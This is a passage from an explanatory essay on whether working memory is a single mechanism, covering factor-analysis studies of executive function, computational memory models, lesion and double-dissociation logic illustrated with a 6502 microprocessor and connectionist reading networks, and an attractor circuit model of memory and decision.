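Brain data help a little more in choosing between the theories. If remembering reuses perceptual systems, the areas that process a color should carry information about it during the delay. Gomez-Lavin points to evidence that many areas across the cortex hold information during the delay, which fits the attention theory better than a single store in the frontal lobe. But Baddeley defined his stores by what they do, so a defender could say that the sketchpad is spread over several areas. Both theories also need a mechanism to direct attention, and calling it an executive doesn't explain how it works.

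### The natural-kind argument

Gomez-Lavin doubts that any single mechanism could account for everything psychologists attribute to working memory. In 2021 he argued that working memory isn't a *natural kind*, a category whose members share an underlying nature that supports prediction. Gold is a standard example. Every sample has atomic number 79, and this helps to explain why all of them behave alike. The argument has three premises:

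1. A natural kind has a single nature, ideally one mechanism that produces its characteristic properties.
2. If working memory is defined broadly, many mechanisms produce it.
3. If it is defined narrowly enough to have one mechanism, that mechanism won't explain most of what psychologists use working memory to explain.

For the second premise, Gomez-Lavin considers the mechanism neuroscientists long favored, in which neurons in the prefrontal cortex keep firing after a stimulus disappears. Similar firing occurs across the cortex and in tasks that seem to test other things, so it isn't sufficient for working memory. It may not be necessary either, because some researchers think cells can hold information without increased firing, for example through changes in calcium levels. The argument that it isn't necessary is weaker, because other researchers attribute much of the evidence for such "activity-silent"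 memory to experimental or statistical artifacts.

As for the third premise, if experimenters found a pattern of brain activity that people need to alphabetize a string of letters, they would have learned something about alphabetizing, but they wouldn't yet have a reason to expect the same pattern when someone thinks through a recipe. Restricting working memory to tasks that require "manipulation" wouldn't help much, because psychologists don't agree on what counts as manipulation. For example, silently repeating a login code refreshes the digits, which could count as manipulation, but an early model classed it as maintenance.

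The argument depends most on its first premise. Without it, someone could accept that many mechanisms produce working memory and still treat working memory as a useful scientific category. Gomez-Lavin writes that little depends on the term "natural kind", and eventually drops it, but he still has to assume some link between a category's explanatory value and a shared mechanism.

A category can support prediction even if its members differ. Philosophers who think of kinds as clusters of properties that tend to occur together usually cite biological species as an example. Tigers vary genetically, but a biologist who studies twenty of them learns a lot about the next one. Jade, by contrast, is a name for two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, and a discovery about the structure of one needn't apply to the other. Working memory would be more like a species than like jade if findings about one working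 memory task carried over to others.

Training studies suggest that practice on one working memory task often does little to improve performance on others. This doesn't rule out a single capacity, because people can learn a trick for remembering digits without enlarging any general capacity. Another test is whether people who do well on one task also do well on others.

Gomez-Lavin's own proposal is compatible with either result. He would keep "working memory" as a name for a family of abilities, describe each task by how much it requires people to maintain and manipulate information, and then look for the mechanisms behind each combination. He notes that the psychologists who adopted the term in 1960 also left the mechanism open, allowing that the memory might be on a sheet of paper.

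### Nine tasks and three factors

Comparing people's scores on different tasks is harder than it sounds, because every task also measures something irrelevant. Someone might do badly on a memory test with words because they read slowly. Factor analysis tries to separate what several tasks share from what is peculiar to each. In its simplest form, it treats person $i$'s score on task $j$ as

$$y_{ij} = \lambda_j f_i + e_{ij},$$

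where $f_i$ is the person's level on an unobserved ability, or *factor*, $\lambda_j$ is how strongly the task depends on it, and $e_{ij}$ is everything else, including measurement error.

Miyake, Friedman and colleagues (2000), in *The Unity and Diversity of Executive Functions*, gave 137 college students three tasks for each of three supposed functions:

- *Shifting* between tasks: alternately adding 3 to numbers and subtracting 3 from them, alternating between judgments of numbers and letters, and alternating between the overall shape of a figure and the small shapes that compose it.
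- *Updating* the contents of working memory: remembering the latest word from each of several categories, remembering the last four letters of a list, and keeping count of tones of different pitches.
- *Inhibition* of habitual responses: looking away from a flash, withholding a response after a stop signal, and naming the ink color of a word that spells a different color (the Stroop task).

The three factors correlated with each other at between 0.42 and 0.63, so any two shared between about 18% and 40% of their variance. When Miyake and colleagues combined all three into one factor, a measure of the model's misfit rose from 20.29 to 36.17, about twice the increase needed to reject the simpler model. Treating the factors as unrelated made the fit worse still. They concluded that the functions are separable but have something in common.

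With 137 people, the estimates were imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation between updating and inhibition ran from 0.30 to 0.96, so it only just excluded 1, the correlation expected if they were the same ability.

The factors also helped explain performance on more complicated tests. Updating best predicted operation span, a common test of working memory capacity, and shifting best predicted errors in the Wisconsin card-sorting task. None of the three predicted how well people did two tasks at once, although the central executive is supposed to coordinate activities.

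These correlations are based on differences between people, so they are an uncertain guide to the parts inside each person. The lengths of people's left and right legs correlate almost perfectly, even though the legs are separate parts. Two tasks that use the same mechanism can also correlate weakly if other demands or measurement errors dominate the scores.

*The Psychometric Structure of Executive Functions* (2023) describes the three-factor model, which separates inhibition, shifting and updating, as the most prominent account of executive function in cognitive psychology, but later results have been mixed. Friedman, Miyake and others found that the inhibition factor was almost indistinguishable from what all nine tasks had in common. They replaced it with a common factor, which they interpreted as the ability to keep a goal in mind, and kept separate factors for shifting and updating.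 Karr and colleagues reviewed 46 samples with 9,756 people in *The unity and diversity of executive functions* (2018). The best-fitting model varied with age, and in preschool children it most often had one or two factors.

Demeyer, De Pue and colleagues (2026), in *Miyake Revisited*, repeated the study with 247 students and seven of the original nine tasks. They replaced tone monitoring with an n-back task and the stop-signal task with a similar task without sound. They prefer the three-factor model, partly because every task depended significantly on its assigned factor. But the case for three factors was much weaker than in 2000. Going from one factor to three reduced the misfit by only 5.43, less than the 7.81 the original study's test would require. Two indices that penalize extra parameters also favored one factor, one barely and the other clearly.

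One problem is that the tasks measure individual differences poorly. No two tasks correlated above 0.29. Demeyer and colleagues split each person's Stroop trials into random halves and estimated the reliability of the scores at 0.20, where 1 would mean no measurement error. With data this noisy, failing to separate two functions is weak evidence that they are the same.

Even a clear common factor might not correspond to a process that all the tasks use. Suppose three unrelated processes, A, B and C, vary equally between people. One test score is A + B, another is B + C, and the third is A + C. Any two tests share one of their two processes, so every correlation is 0.5. A single factor with a loading of $\sqrt{0.5} \approx 0.71$ on each test reproduces these correlations exactly, although no process contributes to all three tests. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* (2021)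 applies a theory of this type, called process overlap theory, to executive tasks and intelligence tests.

*The common factor of executive functions measures nothing but speed of information* (2024) argues that the common factor only reflects how quickly people take in information. If so, much of what working memory tasks share with other executive tasks would come from how people make decisions.

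### From nine tasks to 193 measures

Miyake and colleagues, and later Assem and colleagues, chose tasks to represent functions that psychologists had already named. In *Uncovering the structure of self-regulation through data-driven ontology discovery* (2019), Eisenberg, Bissett and colleagues, including Poldrack, used a broader set of measures to study self-regulation, the ability to control behavior for the sake of long-term goals. They had 522 people complete 37 tasks and 22 questionnaires online, which yielded 129 task measures and 64 questionnaire measures. The battery included tests of memory, impulsivity, risk-taking and personality.

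Tasks and questionnaires that supposedly measured the same traits correlated only weakly, and neither group of measures could predict the other. Eisenberg and colleagues therefore analyzed the two groups separately, and found 12 factors for the questionnaires and 5 for the tasks.

Three of the task factors matched the parameters of the *drift-diffusion model*, a standard model of fast decisions in which a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold. The parameters are the average rate of accumulation, the height of the threshold, and the time taken by everything else, such as seeing the stimulus and moving a finger. A fourth factor covered choices between smaller rewards now and larger ones later. The fifth, "strategic information processing", combined working memory with general intelligence, risk-taking and other measures from slower tasks.

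Working memory may be real even though no factor corresponds to it. Factors, like the axes of a network's activity space, can be rotated and still describe the data equally well, and researchers usually choose the rotation that is easiest to interpret. Eisenberg and colleagues also grouped measures that were close together in this space, regardless of the axes. Digit span and the task of tracking the latest word in each category were in a cluster with *model-based* decision-making, which means choosing by working out each option's consequences. Memory for locations was in a neighboring cluster. Small changes to the factors moved some measures between clusters, so the exact boundaries don't mean much.

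The stop-signal task shows how much the factors a study finds depend on the other tasks in its battery. The time people need to cancel a response is supposed to measure inhibition, but in Eisenberg and colleagues' study it belonged to the same factor as the time for seeing and moving. They point out that without the drift-diffusion measures, they would probably have found a factor for stopping and called it response inhibition.

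In people left out of the fitting, the questionnaire factors explained on average 10% of the variation in outcomes such as smoking, drinking, obesity and mental health, and at most 29%. The task factors explained 1% on average and at most 6%. Individual task measures were unreliable, but the task factors gave similar results when 150 people repeated the tests, so noise alone doesn't explain why they predicted the outcomes so poorly.

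Questionnaires may predict outcomes better because people base their answers on the behavior being predicted. Someone who drinks heavily might conclude from this that they are impulsive, and say so on a questionnaire. Their impulsivity score would then predict drinking because it partly measures drinking, whether or not the brain has a mechanism for impulsivity. The outcomes were also self-reported, so the same biases could affect both the questionnaire answers and the outcomes.

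### One inference process or several components

Two papers from 2026 explicitly model how people do memory tasks, instead of relying on correlations between scores. One derives many features of working memory from a single principle, while the other attributes performance on a learning task to several components.

Gong, Belledonne and Yildirim (2026), in *A single inference process underlies the behavior and neural circuits*, model a task in which people see several colored items, wait, and report the color that was at a given location. Their model, MemGP, keeps an estimate of how strongly it remembers each combination of color and location, along with its uncertainty about that strength. It represents the whole surface with a fixed number of points, usually 100, which all the items share. It writes and maintains memories by minimizing a quantity that, leaving out some scaling, is

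$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(y \mid f)] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p).$$

Here $f$ is memory strength and $q$ is the current estimate of it. The first term is smaller when the estimate agrees with the evidence $y$. The second term penalizes distance from $p$, the model's expectations before it receives any evidence. While the items are visible, $y$ comes from the senses. During the delay, $y$ is the model's own estimate from the previous step, so maintenance is a kind of rehearsal and the second term causes forgetting. To answer, the model draws a random sample from its estimate, adjusts for the other items, and picks the color with the strongest response.

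This reproduces several human results. Recall gets worse as the number of items grows, because more items share the same points. A cue during the delay improves memory for the item it points to. Gong and colleagues model this by giving more weight to rehearsal near that item's location. With four items, the cue reduced the average error from 33.4 to 23.4 degrees on the color wheel. The cued memory still lost about as much strength as the others, but its uncertainty fell more.

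They then derived a recurrent circuit from the same equation, without training it. During the delay, the activities $\mathbf{m}$ of its units follow

$$\tau \dot{\mathbf{m}} = -\mathbf{W}\mathbf{m} + \mathbf{b},$$

where $\mathbf{b}$ is the input from rehearsal, $\tau$ sets the speed, and the connections $\mathbf{W}$ come from the rehearsal and forgetting terms. Units with similar preferences excite each other and inhibit units a little further away, a pattern that earlier circuit models of memory had to assume. In 200 matched trials, the circuit's errors correlated at 0.99 with those of the original model.

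Despite the title, the circuit has two distinguishable parts. Its activity represents the strength of a memory, while a separate set of rapidly changing quantities, which might correspond to temporary changes in synapses, represents the uncertainty. A single principle can therefore produce a system with more than one part. The model also leaves out much of what Baddeley's executive was meant to do, since the experimenters supply the cue and the change in attention. All the results come from simulations of one kind of task, and Gong and colleagues have not yet fitted the model to individual people.

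Bera, Fengler and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling decision dynamics disentangles working memory, cognitive control and reinforcement learning*, fitted their model to behavior from 255 people in four diagnostic groups. They mainly compared 67 people with schizophrenia to 87 healthy controls. Participants learned by trial and error which of three responses went with each stimulus. Each of the ten blocks had two to five new stimuli, shown ten times each.

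People can solve this task in two ways. They can remember what worked last time, which is fast but fails when there are too many stimuli or too many trials in between. Or they can learn gradually from reward, a process called reinforcement learning. The model assumes that people do both. After a reward $r$, each system changes its value $Q$ for the chosen response by

$$Q \leftarrow Q + \alpha\,(r - Q).$$

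In the working memory system, $\alpha$ is 1, so a single trial replaces the old value, but the new value decays over later trials. In the reinforcement learning system, $\alpha$ is small and nothing decays. A weighted average of the two systems' preferences determines how fast evidence builds up for each response. The model outputs the response whose evidence reaches a threshold first.

Working memory and gradual learning usually favor the same response, so it is hard to tell from choices alone which one is responsible. Response times help to separate them, because gradual learning speeds up responses gradually. Bera and colleagues checked this with a final test in which people chose which of two earlier stimuli had earned more reward. So many trials had passed by then that working memory should no longer have helped. In controls, the learning rates from the full model predicted accuracy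 to within about 2 percentage points on average, while a model fitted only to choices overestimated it by about 5 points. The full model's advantage was not significant on a measure averaged over all test trials, many of which involved stimuli of similar value.

The threshold also rose with the number of stimuli in the block. People were slower in blocks with more stimuli from the first trials, before they had received feedback. Bera and colleagues interpret this as cognitive control, meaning that people expect a harder block and respond more cautiously. Recognizing a stimulus from a larger set might also take longer, so the data don't quite show that control caused the slowing.

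Three parameters differed credibly between the groups:

| Parameter | Controls | Schizophrenia |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory decay | 0.096 | 0.366 |
| Reinforcement learning rate | 0.0073 | 0.0045 |
| Rise in threshold per added stimulus | 0.054 | 0.041 |

If decay removes that fraction of a memory on each trial, a control would keep about 74% of an association after three trials and a patient about 26%. Patients also had a lower estimated working memory capacity (2.1 items against 2.7), but this difference was too uncertain to show that the groups' capacities really differed. An earlier analysis of the same data, based only on choices, had found a difference in memory decay but not in learning rate.

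The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest, because Gong and colleagues unify the writing, storage and retrieval of a memory, while Bera and colleagues separate memory from slower learning and from caution. MemGP could in principle replace the simple decay rule in Bera and colleagues' larger model. But Bera and colleagues assumed the division between working memory and reinforcement learning when they built their model, rather than discovering it in their data. They then showed that they could estimate the model's parameters separately and use them to predict new choices.

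### Predicting illness without naming a part

Faster forgetting, slower learning and less caution can all lower accuracy on the learning task. If a clinic used accuracy as a working memory score, it would help distinguish patients from controls, and a low score might be a useful warning sign. But the score would predict illness because several different problems affect it, so a low score alone would not show which problem a patient had.

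Splitting the score into parameters helps, but a single parameter can still reflect several causes. In MemGP, recall errors increase at every number of items when there are fewer shared points, a stronger pull toward prior expectations, or a broader spread from each memory to similar colors and locations. A "poor working memory" score could reflect any of these, so two patients with the same score might need different treatments.

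People diagnosed with schizophrenia also differ in other ways, such as taking antipsychotic drugs. These drugs block dopamine, which is involved in learning from reward, so Bera and colleagues acknowledge that the lower learning rate could come from treatment rather than from schizophrenia. Comparing diagnostic groups can't isolate the three parameters, because all three differ at once. A double dissociation, in which one drug changed memory decay but not the learning rate and another drug did the reverse, would be much better evidence that the two depend on separate parts of the brain.

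## What damage to a microprocessor shows about tasks and parts

Imaging shows which regions are active during a task, while brain damage shows which regions are necessary for it. *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability* (2026) describes this as the main advantage of studying brain damage. The same paper reports that the location of the damage predicts over 60% of the variation in the severity of chronic aphasia, a lasting language impairment.

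But a task can depend on a region that isn't specialized for it, and nobody understands the brain well enough to check whether an interpretation is right. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) therefore tried neuroscience methods on a computer chip, which engineers understand at every level.

### A chip with three behaviors

The chip was the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari game console. The Visual6502 group had removed the casing, photographed the silicon under a microscope and traced the connections between its 3,510 transistors. Their simulation is accurate enough to run the original games. Jonas and Kording chose *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, and treated them as three behaviors of one animal.

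They then damaged each transistor in turn by forcing its input high, and started each game. A transistor is a switch, and this kept it on. If the system failed to draw the first frame of a game, they counted that game as lost.

| Games lost | Transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.)

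Someone who knew nothing about computers might conclude that some of the 186 are *Donkey Kong* transistors. Jonas and Kording call this kind of conclusion "grossly misleading". Their 2016 preprint called the transistors "uniquely responsible" for a game, which the published paper changed to "uniquely necessary". Even the second phrase is easy to misread, because *Donkey Kong* also needs the 1,560 transistors that every game needs. Its "uniquely necessary" transistors are only the ones it needs that the other two games don't.

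### Why no transistor is for Donkey Kong

The chip repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and carries it out, for example by adding two numbers held in small stores called registers. The arithmetic logic unit does the addition using one-bit adders, which are made of logic gates, each built from a few transistors. None of these parts is specific to *Donkey Kong*, because the game is a list of instructions in memory.

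A transistor whose function is to help carry digits in addition could still matter to only one game. Suppose damage stops an adder from carrying a 1 out of the last binary digit. The chip still adds 2 + 1 correctly, because 10 + 01 = 11 involves no carrying. But when it adds 3 + 1, or 11 + 01 in binary, it gets 10, or 2, instead of 100, or 4. If only *Donkey Kong* needs a sum like this before its first frame, only *Donkey Kong* fails to start. A fourth game that needed the same carry would fail too. Jonas and Kording accordingly expected their single-game results not to generalize to other games.

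This function becomes clear when the chip is described in terms of adders and registers, a level between the transistors and the games. Jonas and Kording write that a better theory would have helped, because someone who knew the chip had adders could have searched for them. Recording the chip's activity didn't help much. They found five transistors whose switching varied strongly with the brightness of the most recently displayed pixel, but none of the five was directly related to brightness.

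The counts also depend on the kind of damage and the test, so the 1,565 transistors in the top row are not necessarily idle. A transistor stuck on does no harm if the program only ever needs it on, so forcing the same transistors off would probably give different numbers. A transistor that a game uses only after the first frame also counts as having no effect.

### From a double dissociation to separate mechanisms

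If disabling one transistor stops only *Donkey Kong* and disabling another stops only *Space Invaders*, the two results form a double dissociation, even though the chip has no separate mechanism for either game.

Neuropsychologists look for double dissociations because a single dissociation proves little. *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson, 2024) gives the example of a person with an injured knee who can walk normally but can't run. Both activities use the knee, but running demands more of it. To rule out the possibility that one task just demands more of the same part, researchers look for a second patient with the opposite problem.

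In *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, Bullinaria (2005) reviews a well-known example from reading. One patient, KT, could read every regular word and every made-up word, but only 47% of words with irregular spellings. Another, WB, could read 90% of real words but not even the simplest made-up ones. Researchers usually infer that people have one mechanism for applying spelling rules and another for recognizing whole words, and that each patient had lost a different one.

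This inference needs several extra assumptions. One is that the two patients don't just have different amounts of a single resource left. Suppose patient A scores 90% on task 1 and 70% on task 2, while patient B scores 20% and 40%. Each does better on a different task, but A beats B on both, so B may simply have more damage to the same mechanism. The stronger pattern is

$$P_A(1) > P_B(1) \quad\text{and}\quad P_B(2) > P_A(2),$$

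where $P_A(1)$ is A's score on task 1. If both tasks relied on one resource, and more of it never made anyone worse, then A's higher score on task 1 would mean that A had more of the resource. A would then do at least as well as B on task 2, which contradicts the second inequality. KT and WB show the stronger pattern.

Brains reorganize after an injury, which can change the pattern of impairment. This challenges another assumption, that damage removes a part and leaves the rest working as before. Welbourne and Lambon Ralph damaged a network that had learned to read single words and then retrained it. Immediately after the damage, the effect of a word's spelling depended only slightly on how common the word was. This was the pattern they were looking for, and retraining turned it into a strong dissociation.

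The most important assumption here is that the boundaries between mechanisms match the boundaries between tasks. Bullinaria mentions a simple counterexample from the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice. Damage to different places in the visual cortex causes blindness in different parts of the visual field. This is a double dissociation, but two such places can be next to each other on one continuous map, with no natural boundary between them.

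Even the single toy neuron that adds up its inputs can produce a double dissociation between memory and decision. Suppose one injury makes it leaky, so it keeps only half its activity from each step to the next. In the memory task, a single input of +1 shrinks to about 0.001 after ten steps, too little for any realistic readout to detect. In a dots trial with inputs −1, +1, +1, +1, the activity ends at 1.625, which still gives the correct answer, "right". Now suppose a different injury makes the neuron lock after its first input and ignore later ones. It retains a single input perfectly but answers "left" on the dots trial. The neuron's feedback connection and input connection could reasonably count as separate parts, but neither is a memory part or a decision part, because both tasks use both connections.

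### Concrete and abstract words

Plaut (1995), in *Double dissociation without modularity*, demonstrated the same problem in a trained network. He was responding to some researchers' inference that the brain stores the meanings of concrete and abstract words separately. They based it on two patients with reading disorders who showed the stronger pattern, a double dissociation. PW could read 67% of concrete words but only 13% of abstract ones, while CAV could read 55% of abstract words and 36% of concrete ones.

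The network came from *Deep dyslexia* (Plaut and Shallice, 1993). It learned to turn the spellings of 40 four-letter words into their meanings, and the meanings into pronunciations. Half the words were concrete and half abstract, in pairs such as "tart" and "tact". Each meaning was a pattern over 98 features, such as "found in woods" or "involves change". Concrete words had 18.2 features on average and abstract words 4.7, on the theory that an abstract word has less meaning outside a sentence.

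Activity reached the meaning units by a direct pathway from the letters. The meaning units also exchanged signals with ten "clean-up" units, which pulled a rough pattern toward the nearest meaning the network had learned. Each learned meaning was therefore an attractor, a state the network returns to after a small disturbance.

Plaut and Shallice removed connections at random, 50 times for each location and level of damage. When they removed 20% of the connections from the letter units, the network read 52.7% of concrete words correctly and 25.4% of abstract ones. When they removed 50% of the connections from the meaning units to the clean-up units, it read 43.5% of concrete words correctly and 56.4% of abstract ones.

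The whole network takes part in reading both concrete and abstract words, but the two kinds depend on its pathways to different degrees. Concrete words have many features that the clean-up units can use, so the network can still read a concrete word after damage to the direct pathway. Abstract words get little help from clean-up and depend more on the direct pathway, so the network can still read many of them when the clean-up pathway is badly damaged. A researcher who named the pathways "abstract" and "concrete" would predict the effects of damage fairly well but misdescribe what both pathways do.

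Plaut described the network as having no separable components, but Bullinaria replied that the two damaged locations contribute differently and that the disagreement is over the word "module". If a modular network is one whose parts can be disrupted separately, each with its own effect, then this network is modular, though it isn't divided by type of word. So the double dissociation was good evidence that the network has more than one part, but poor evidence of what those parts are.

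Plaut's results for individual lesions are more troubling for the method. As Malharin and colleagues describe them, damage to the direct pathway usually hurt performance on abstract words more, and damage to the clean-up pathway usually hurt performance on concrete words more, but random damage to either pathway could produce either deficit. Neuropsychologists often rely on single patients and tend to publish the most striking cases, so two published patients with opposite deficits could have damage to the same pathway.

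Malharin and colleagues repeated the test on a simpler network, with only letter units and interconnected meaning units. They trained ten copies from different starting points and made ten damaged versions of each, giving 100 damaged networks at every level of damage. When the damage was to the connections from letters to meanings, most networks did worse on abstract words than on concrete ones, but at every level some showed the reverse. Damage among the meaning units almost always impaired performance on concrete words more.

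This is weaker support than it sounds, because Malharin and colleagues counted even small differences, and among 100 randomly damaged networks a few will usually go against the trend. They also scored each network by the distance between its output and the correct pattern of features. Concrete words have more features, so a network that activated none would score worse on them.

Small networks can also exaggerate the effects of individual lesions. In one of Bullinaria's simulations with 30 intermediate units, many single connections contributed more to an output than its final total, because other connections canceled them out. Removing one could change the answer drastically. With 100 units this was rare. Bullinaria and Nick Chater also found that apparent double dissociations turned into single ones as networks grew. The networks of Plaut and Shallice had ten units in each intermediate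 and clean-up layer, so some of the scatter between lesions may come from their size. But Bullinaria later produced a strong double dissociation even in a large, fully distributed network, by carefully balancing how common words were against how regular they were and using two kinds of damage.

Chater concludes that double dissociations can't be a general method for discovering modules, but that evidence from patients still constrains theories. If no network of a certain type can lose the ability to read made-up words while still reading real ones, as the patient WB did, then WB's case is evidence against that type of network.

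### Better tasks and larger ablations

A natural objection to the microprocessor study is that games are the wrong tasks. SelfAwarePatterns' *Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?* (2017), a blog post, compares it to damaging someone's brain and testing only whether they can still play *Donkey Kong*. The blogger would rather test what the chip is built to do, such as adding, comparing, and storing and retrieving data. Jonas and Kording largely agree, writing that lesions would have been far more informative if they had controlled exactly which code the chip was running. But choosing addition as a test requires knowing or guessing that addition is one of the chip's operations. For a brain, the guesses come from a cognitive ontology, which is itself in dispute.

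The same blog post argues that brains are organized differently. A fast general-purpose chip can do almost everything in software. Neurons are about a million times slower, so a brain has to build more of its abilities into its physical structure, and injuries to particular regions do often remove particular abilities. This is a good reason not to expect the effects of brain damage to resemble the results in the table of transistors. But it doesn't explain the problem with Plaut's network, where naming parts after the words they affect is misleading even though the network has no software.

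Artificial networks fall somewhere in between. Training shapes their connections to suit particular tasks, so part of a trained network could be specialized for a task, whereas no 6502 transistor is specialized for *Donkey Kong*. But giving a language model its task in a prompt is a little like loading a program.

Removing larger parts might also be more informative than removing single transistors. In *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, Brown (2014) imagines a neuropsychologist who examines a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows. All those with display problems have damaged video cards, so she correctly infers that the display needs the card. "Video" is a much better label than "*Donkey Kong*", although she still can't explain how the card works. Jonas and Kording make a similar point about removing their system's whole graphics chip. Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer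 the brain like a computer?* considers building up a description of the whole by testing each module in turn, but notes that nobody knows what the brain's modules are, or whether it has a hierarchy like the chip's.

Researchers can also test lesion methods on simulated data, where they decide which tissue supports each function. *Deep Variational Lesion-Deficit Mapping* (2023) divides the brain's gray matter into 16 simulated functional areas, based on 2,095 maps of activity associated with terms for cognition and behavior. Researchers can then score a method on how well it finds the right tissue. This tests whether a method can locate a function that exists as described, but not whether the description is right, which was the problem with both the games and the words.

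### From a needed part to a named function

An ablation result supports only the claim that the system fails a certain task under certain conditions when an experimenter alters a part in a certain way. To name the part's function, researchers need to describe what it does to its inputs, and that description should predict results on tasks that were not used to find the part. If the part's function is to carry a 1 out of the last digit, then damaging it will stop all the programs that need that carry and no others, whatever the game. *Donkey Kong* should also start again if an experimenter supplies the missing carry from outside.

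The same tests apply when the part is a direction in activity space or a feature of a language model. Suppose that ablating part of a network makes it fail a task that requires remembering where a spot appeared. The network may have failed to register the spot, to hold its location or to produce the response. If it succeeds when the spot stays on the screen, problems with registering the spot or responding become unlikely, and the part probably helps to hold information over a delay. If the network also starts to misjudge the direction of moving dots, especially when the decisive evidence comes early, "holds and adds up its input" would describe the part better than "working memory" or "decision-making".

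## A circuit model that both remembers and decides

The toy neuron would make a poor memory because it adds up all its input. If it is holding a +1 and a flash on the other side adds −1, its total returns to 0 and the memory is lost. This would be correct in the dots task, where both early and late evidence should count. But someone who has to remember where a spot appeared needs to keep the location despite whatever else flashes on the screen.

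A circuit that does both tasks must therefore meet conflicting demands. Murray and colleagues studied how well a single circuit can meet them and then whether two connected circuits do better. They named the two circuits after the posterior parietal cortex, toward the back of the brain, and the prefrontal cortex, at the front. Neurons in both regions stay active while monkeys remember a location and gradually increase their firing while monkeys weigh evidence.

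### Holding a memory

The basic module has two populations of excitatory neurons, A and B. Population A responds to one stimulus, such as a spot on the left, and B responds to the other. Neurons in the same population excite each other. Both populations drive a shared pool of inhibitory neurons, which suppresses them, so in effect A and B inhibit each other. To keep the equations short, Murray and colleagues left out the inhibitory neurons and gave the connections between A and B negative weights.

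Each population has one main variable, $S$, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far its signals have opened NMDA receptors. These are receptors at synapses that stay open for tens of milliseconds after a signal arrives. The variable changes according to

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = -\frac{S}{\tau} + \gamma\,(1-S)\,r(I),$$

where $\tau$ is 60 milliseconds and $\gamma$ is 0.641. The first term makes $S$ decay when the population stops firing. The second makes it rise with the firing rate $r$, but more slowly as $S$ approaches 1, because fewer closed receptors remain. The firing rate depends on the input current $I$:

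$$r(I) = \frac{aI-b}{1-\exp[-c\,(aI-b)]},$$

with $a = 270$ Hz/nA, $b = 108$ Hz and $c = 0.154$ s. This curve is nearly flat for weak currents and nearly straight for strong ones. A current of 0.33 nA gives about 1 spike per second, and 0.5 nA gives about 27. For population A, the current is

$$I_A = J_{\text{same}}S_A + J_{\text{diff}}S_B + I_0 + I_{\text{noise}} + I_{\text{app}}.$$

Here $J_{\text{same}}$ is the positive weight of A's connections to itself, $J_{\text{diff}}$ is the negative weight of B's connections to A, $I_0$ is a constant background current of 0.334 nA, and $I_{\text{app}}$ is the current from the stimulus.

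In these equations, more firing raises $S$, which raises the current, which raises the firing rate further. If $J_{\text{same}}$ is large enough, this feedback loop can have more than one stable state. Without a stimulus, the module has three: both populations nearly silent, A active and B silent, or B active and A silent. Each is an attractor, like the learned meanings in Plaut and Shallice's reading network. Two unstable states lie between the resting state and the memory states, like ridges between valleys. Wong and Wang (2006), in *A Recurrent Network Mechanism of Time Integration in Perceptual Decisions*, found these five states in the model that Murray and colleagues built on, which reduces a simulation of 2,000 neurons to two variables.

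To store a memory, the module starts at rest and receives a brief current into A. The current pushes the module over a ridge into a valley, and A's excitation of itself keeps A active after the current ends. Noise does little harm because the module slides back toward the bottom of the valley. The toy neuron has no valleys and stays at whatever total it has reached, so noise in its input would accumulate during the delay. But it can hold any number, while the module can hold only "A" or "B".

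### Reaching a decision

In the dots task, the two populations receive currents of $I_e(1+c')$ and $I_e(1-c')$ at the same time, where $I_e$ is 0.0118 nA and the contrast $c'$ is higher when the evidence is clearer. If $c'$ is 0, the currents are equal and only noise can favor one side.

This extra current replaces the resting state with a balance point at which both populations fire at about 19 Hz. The balance point is a *saddle point*, which means it attracts the module from some directions and repels it in others. If both populations fire too little or too much, the module moves toward the balance point. If one fires more than the other, the difference grows.

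A trial therefore has two phases. At first the two populations' firing rates rise together and are hard to tell apart. Then evidence and noise give one population the lead, and it suppresses the other until only the leader is strongly active, a process called winner-take-all competition. The decision happens when the winner's firing rate reaches a threshold.

Near the saddle point, the module's activity changes slowly. According to *Neural dynamics implement a flexible decision bound with a fixed firing rate*, this lets such a circuit gather evidence for much longer than the time constants of its neurons and synapses. The slowing also explains why errors take longer than correct responses. When weak evidence favors A, the module starts on A's side of the boundary between the two outcomes. To choose B, it has to cross that boundary, which usually takes it close to the saddle point. Monkeys'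 errors in the dots task are also slower than their correct responses. Wong and Wang's model needed 7.2% of the dots to move together to reach 82% accuracy, and the monkeys needed 7.4%.

When the dots disappear, the three valleys return and the winning population stays active. This activity holds the decision until the module can respond, without a separate memory store.

The circuit was originally designed only to model working memory. In Middlebrooks (2025), *Xiao-Jing Wang outlines the future of theoretical neuroscience*, Wang recalls struggling for months with the model. Strong excitation made the activity grow out of control, and adding strong inhibition didn't stabilize it, because excitation was faster. Slow excitation through NMDA receptors solved the problem. Wang then took the memory model "from the shelf", applied it to the dots task, and found that it explained almost everything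 in the monkey recordings. Slow excitation also helped the circuit gather evidence. When Wong and Wang replaced half of it with faster transmission, the fraction of dots that had to move together for the same accuracy rose from 4.8% to 9.4%.

### The tradeoff

Murray and colleagues describe the connections within a module with two numbers:

$$J_S = J_{\text{same}} - J_{\text{diff}}, \qquad J_T = J_{\text{same}} + J_{\text{diff}}.$$

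They call $J_S$ the *structure*. Since $J_{\text{diff}}$ is negative, the structure adds the strength of self-excitation to the strength of mutual inhibition. They call $J_T$ the *tone*, which is the net input a population gets when both are equally active. Solving for the weights gives

$$J_{\text{same}} = \frac{J_T + J_S}{2}, \qquad J_{\text{diff}} = \frac{J_T - J_S}{2}.$$

They compared two modules with the same tone (0.28387 nA) but different structure. The decision times in this table come from their simulations, and the firing rates and time constants follow from the equations without noise.

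| | Weaker module | Stronger module |
|---|---|---|
| Structure $J_S$ | 0.35 nA | 0.4182 nA |
| Weight within a population | 0.317 nA | 0.351 nA |
| Weight between populations | −0.033 nA | −0.067 nA |
| Firing rate at rest | 2.4 Hz | 2.4 Hz |
| Firing rate of the remembered population | 21 Hz | 39 Hz |
| Time constant for leaving the balance point | 590 ms | 130 ms |
| Median decision time with equal inputs | 560 ms | 430 ms |

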